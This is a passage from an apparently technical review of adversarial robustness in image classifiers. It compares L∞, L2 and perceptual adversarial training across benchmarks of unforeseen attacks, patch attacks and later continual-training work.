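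A score of 100 means the model does as well as a specialist. The last column averages the six scores. The budgets are on the pixel scale from 0 to 255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score on L∞ attacks | Average on six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, ε = 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
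| L2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L∞, ε = 16, and L2, ε = 4,800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

L∞ training with a budget of 4 triples the score on attacks absent from training. Raising the budget to 16 improves the L∞ score by 17 points but lowers the score on those unforeseen attacks by almost five. A higher L∞ score therefore doesn't always mean that a network is more robust in general.

The benchmark by Kang and colleagues includes no patch attack, although its Snow attack is partly local because it covers small, randomly placed regions. Kang and colleagues left out eyeglass frames and stop-sign stickers because these need a physical object and apply only to certain images. They describe the tests by Wu and colleagues as limited to occlusions on narrow datasets.

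Their formula also works for patches, at least roughly. With Li and Ji's best occlusion-trained network as the specialist, their L∞-trained network scores about 48 over patches of 2% and 5%. That is close to the 42 that L∞ training scored on the six unforeseen attacks, so the patch result on ImageNet is quite typical by this measure. Lo and Patel's video result is not typical, since L∞ training would score only about 7 against their rectangles. Both calculations use far fewer attack sizes than the benchmark requires.

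### A larger set of unforeseen attacks

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) rewrote the benchmark under the same title, with nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new. The paper keeps its original date, but the new version seems to be from the same year as *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (2023), which also described eighteen new attacks. The main score is the average accuracy on full ImageNet under eight of the nineteen attacks. In a test on 200 classes, people labeled 91% of the attacked images correctly, so the attacks mostly leave the content recognizable.

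The Prison attack was inspired by adversarial patches. It lays gray bars across the picture and optimizes only the pixels in the bars. At the medium setting, its variables have a limit of 0.03, so it is much weaker than a patch with unrestricted pixel values. Prison isn't one of the eight attacks that count toward the score. Of those eight, Snow, Gabor and Kaleidoscope cover parts of the picture. Kaleidoscope overlays colored polygons and optimizes their colors and borders.

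| Network | Average of eight | Snow | Gabor | Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, L∞-trained | 10.0% | 15.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, L2-trained | 13.9% | 15.4% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| ViT-base, L∞-trained | 25.8% | 27.1% | 19.5% | 8.1% |
| DINOv2, no adversarial training | 27.7% | 14.2% | 29.9% | 46.2% |

L∞ training of a ResNet-50 helped against snow, but hardly at all against Gabor noise or polygons. The result of a patch study that tests only one kind of occlusion could therefore depend on which kind it uses. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline, but its whole advantage on ResNet-50 comes from the JPEG attack, where it scored 39.7% and L∞ training scored 6.9%. Without JPEG, L2 training averages 10.2% and L∞ training 10.4%. The benchmark gives no reason to expect L2 training to do better against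 local attacks.

Even random, unoptimized polygons cut an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.2% to 6.3%, while a small ordinary vision transformer kept 47.7%. The attack therefore measures how well a network classifies partly covered images at least as much as it measures adversarial robustness. Network design and training data seem to matter more for classifying such images than L∞ training does.

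DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained on unlabeled images, has the highest average in the table, but that figure is doubtful because all eight benchmark attacks rely on PGD. Under L∞ attack, DINOv2 kept 15.3% accuracy against ordinary PGD but 0.0% against the stronger attacks from AutoAttack, while the L∞-trained ResNet-50 fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%. Better-optimized attacks might well put the L∞-trained transformer ahead of DINOv2.

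Other training methods can also add to the robustness from L∞ training. On the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, PixMix, which blends training pictures with fractals and similar patterns, scored 15.0% by itself. L∞ training at 4/255 scored 37.3%, and the combination scored 45.1%, with higher clean accuracy than L∞ training alone. The highest CIFAR-10 scores in Kaufmann and colleagues' tables are about 51%. One came from a method that learns which training changes to use for several norms, and others came from ordinary Lp training on a thousand times more data, generated by a diffusion model.

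### Perceptual distance instead of a norm

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the Lp budget with an estimate of how different two pictures look to a person. The estimate is the straight-line distance between the two pictures' activations in a neural network, after the activations in each layer are normalized. Perceptual adversarial training has the usual min-max form, but the attacker can make any change that keeps this distance below a limit. In their study with human viewers, the distance correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed an attack.

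"Perceptual Adversarial Robustness" reports tests of networks on five attacks (L∞, L2, JPEG, warping and recoloring), none of which were used to train the perceptual network. On ImageNet-100, that network classified 32.5% of images correctly under all five attacks (its union accuracy), compared with 12.3% for L2 training and 0.5% for L∞ training. On CIFAR-10, the best perceptual version reached 27.8%, while training on the tested attacks together reached at most 21.4%. The defense is far from complete, since the strongest perceptual attack reduced the best ImageNet-100 network's accuracy to 2.4%.

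L∞ training helped much more against some unseen attacks than others. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under recoloring from 0.4% to 54.5%, higher than the network's 49.0% under L∞ attacks. Under warping, it raised accuracy only from 0.0% to 4.8%. The 13.5-point gain that Croce and Hein found against 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10 falls between the two. Attack strengths aren't comparable across these tests, but patches don't stand out as the attack against which L∞ training helps least.

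Laidlaw and colleagues excluded patches from their threat model because people may notice them, and did not test any. Their method, perceptual training, also did less well on attacks chosen by others. In the original paper, it led by 15 points on average accuracy under unseen attacks, but on an ImageNet-100 version of the later benchmark it averaged 26.2%, compared with 25.0% for L2 training. Kaufmann and colleagues picked a strong L2 baseline, which may explain part of the difference. Adding a penalty that keeps the network's internal features stable raised the perceptual training score to 29.5%.

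### Work from 2025 and 2026

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, assume that new attacks will keep appearing. They train a network on one attack, deploy it, and fine-tune it briefly each time someone discovers another. Fine-tuning tends to erase resistance to earlier attacks. To preserve more of that resistance, they penalize how far an attack moves the network's logits, the raw class scores that the network converts into probabilities.

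Their justification is a bound on how much worse a network can do under one attack than under another. With high probability,

gap in loss ≤ M × (average largest logit shift under attack 1 + average largest logit shift under attack 2) + a sampling term,

where M limits how fast the loss can change with the logits. For patches the bound offers little comfort. Suppose an L2 attack shifts the logits by 1 and a patch shifts them by 9. Halving the first shift lowers the sum only from 10 to 9.5, unless the training also happens to reduce the second.

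The penalty raised union accuracy across L2 attacks, warping and recoloring by 5.48 points. Dai and colleagues used 12 attack types, including the eight from the later benchmark, but none were patches. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* also leaves out patches.

Another approach, purification, cleans the image before the model classifies it. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports that adversarial training, including perceptual adversarial training, works well only against the attacks used in training, while purification transfers better across norms. Adversarial training was more consistent than purification across different attacks within a single L∞ budget. Neither comparison concerns patches.

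*The Unseen Adversaries* tests patches made on other networks. They cut a ResNet-18's accuracy from 76.1% to 29.8% and a VGG-16's from 78.3% to 46.5%. Adding random impulse noise to patched images reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 60.9% to 12.5%, while two vision transformers kept most of theirs. A defense that handles patches without added noise may therefore fail on images from a noisy camera. The tested networks appear to have had no adversarial training, so the results don't show whether Lp training would have helped.

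The best average is therefore about 28% on the later ImageNet benchmark, or 26% if the DINOv2 figure is unreliable, and about 51% on its CIFAR-10 version. No benchmark has comparable results for white-box patches on models that never trained on them. ImageNet-Patch comes closest, but it uses transferred patches.

### A narrow fit or a useful base

This evidence may mean that Lp robustness is narrowly fitted to one benchmark. L∞ training with larger budgets raised the L∞ score but lowered the score on unforeseen attacks, and it left a union accuracy of 0.5% in the perceptual study. Tramèr and Boneh's proof that resisting L∞ attacks conflicts with resisting small rotations and shifts is consistent with this. If so, a new local attack should defeat an L∞-trained network almost as easily as an ordinary one, and a higher L∞ score should not predict better results. The polygon attack on ResNet-50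 fits this prediction almost perfectly.

On the other reading, Lp robustness is a base that further training can extend. L∞ training raised the average on unforeseen attacks from 14 to 42 in the first benchmark and from 1.6% to 10.0% in the second, and adding PixMix raised it further. Li and colleagues' composite training of person detectors also fits this reading, since it started from an adversarially trained backbone. If the reading is right, an L∞-trained network should keep clearly more accuracy under a new local attack than an ordinary network of the same design, though much less than one trained on that attack. Brief fine-tuning on the new attack should also recover more accuracy if it starts from the L∞-trained network. The results for CIFAR-10 frames and white-box patches on ImageNet agree with the first prediction, but the second remains untested for patches.

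The evidence so far favors the second reading for moderate L∞ budgets and the first for large ones. Against a new attack that covers one or two percent of a photograph, a reasonable guess is that adversarial training improves accuracy by 10 to 20 points over ordinary training, and the gain should shrink as the covered area grows. Measuring accuracy under patches as the training ε rises from 4 to 16 would be a sharper test, because the two readings imply different results. If accuracy falls, as the average on the six unforeseen attacks did, developers who train for a higher L∞ score are reducing protection against patches.
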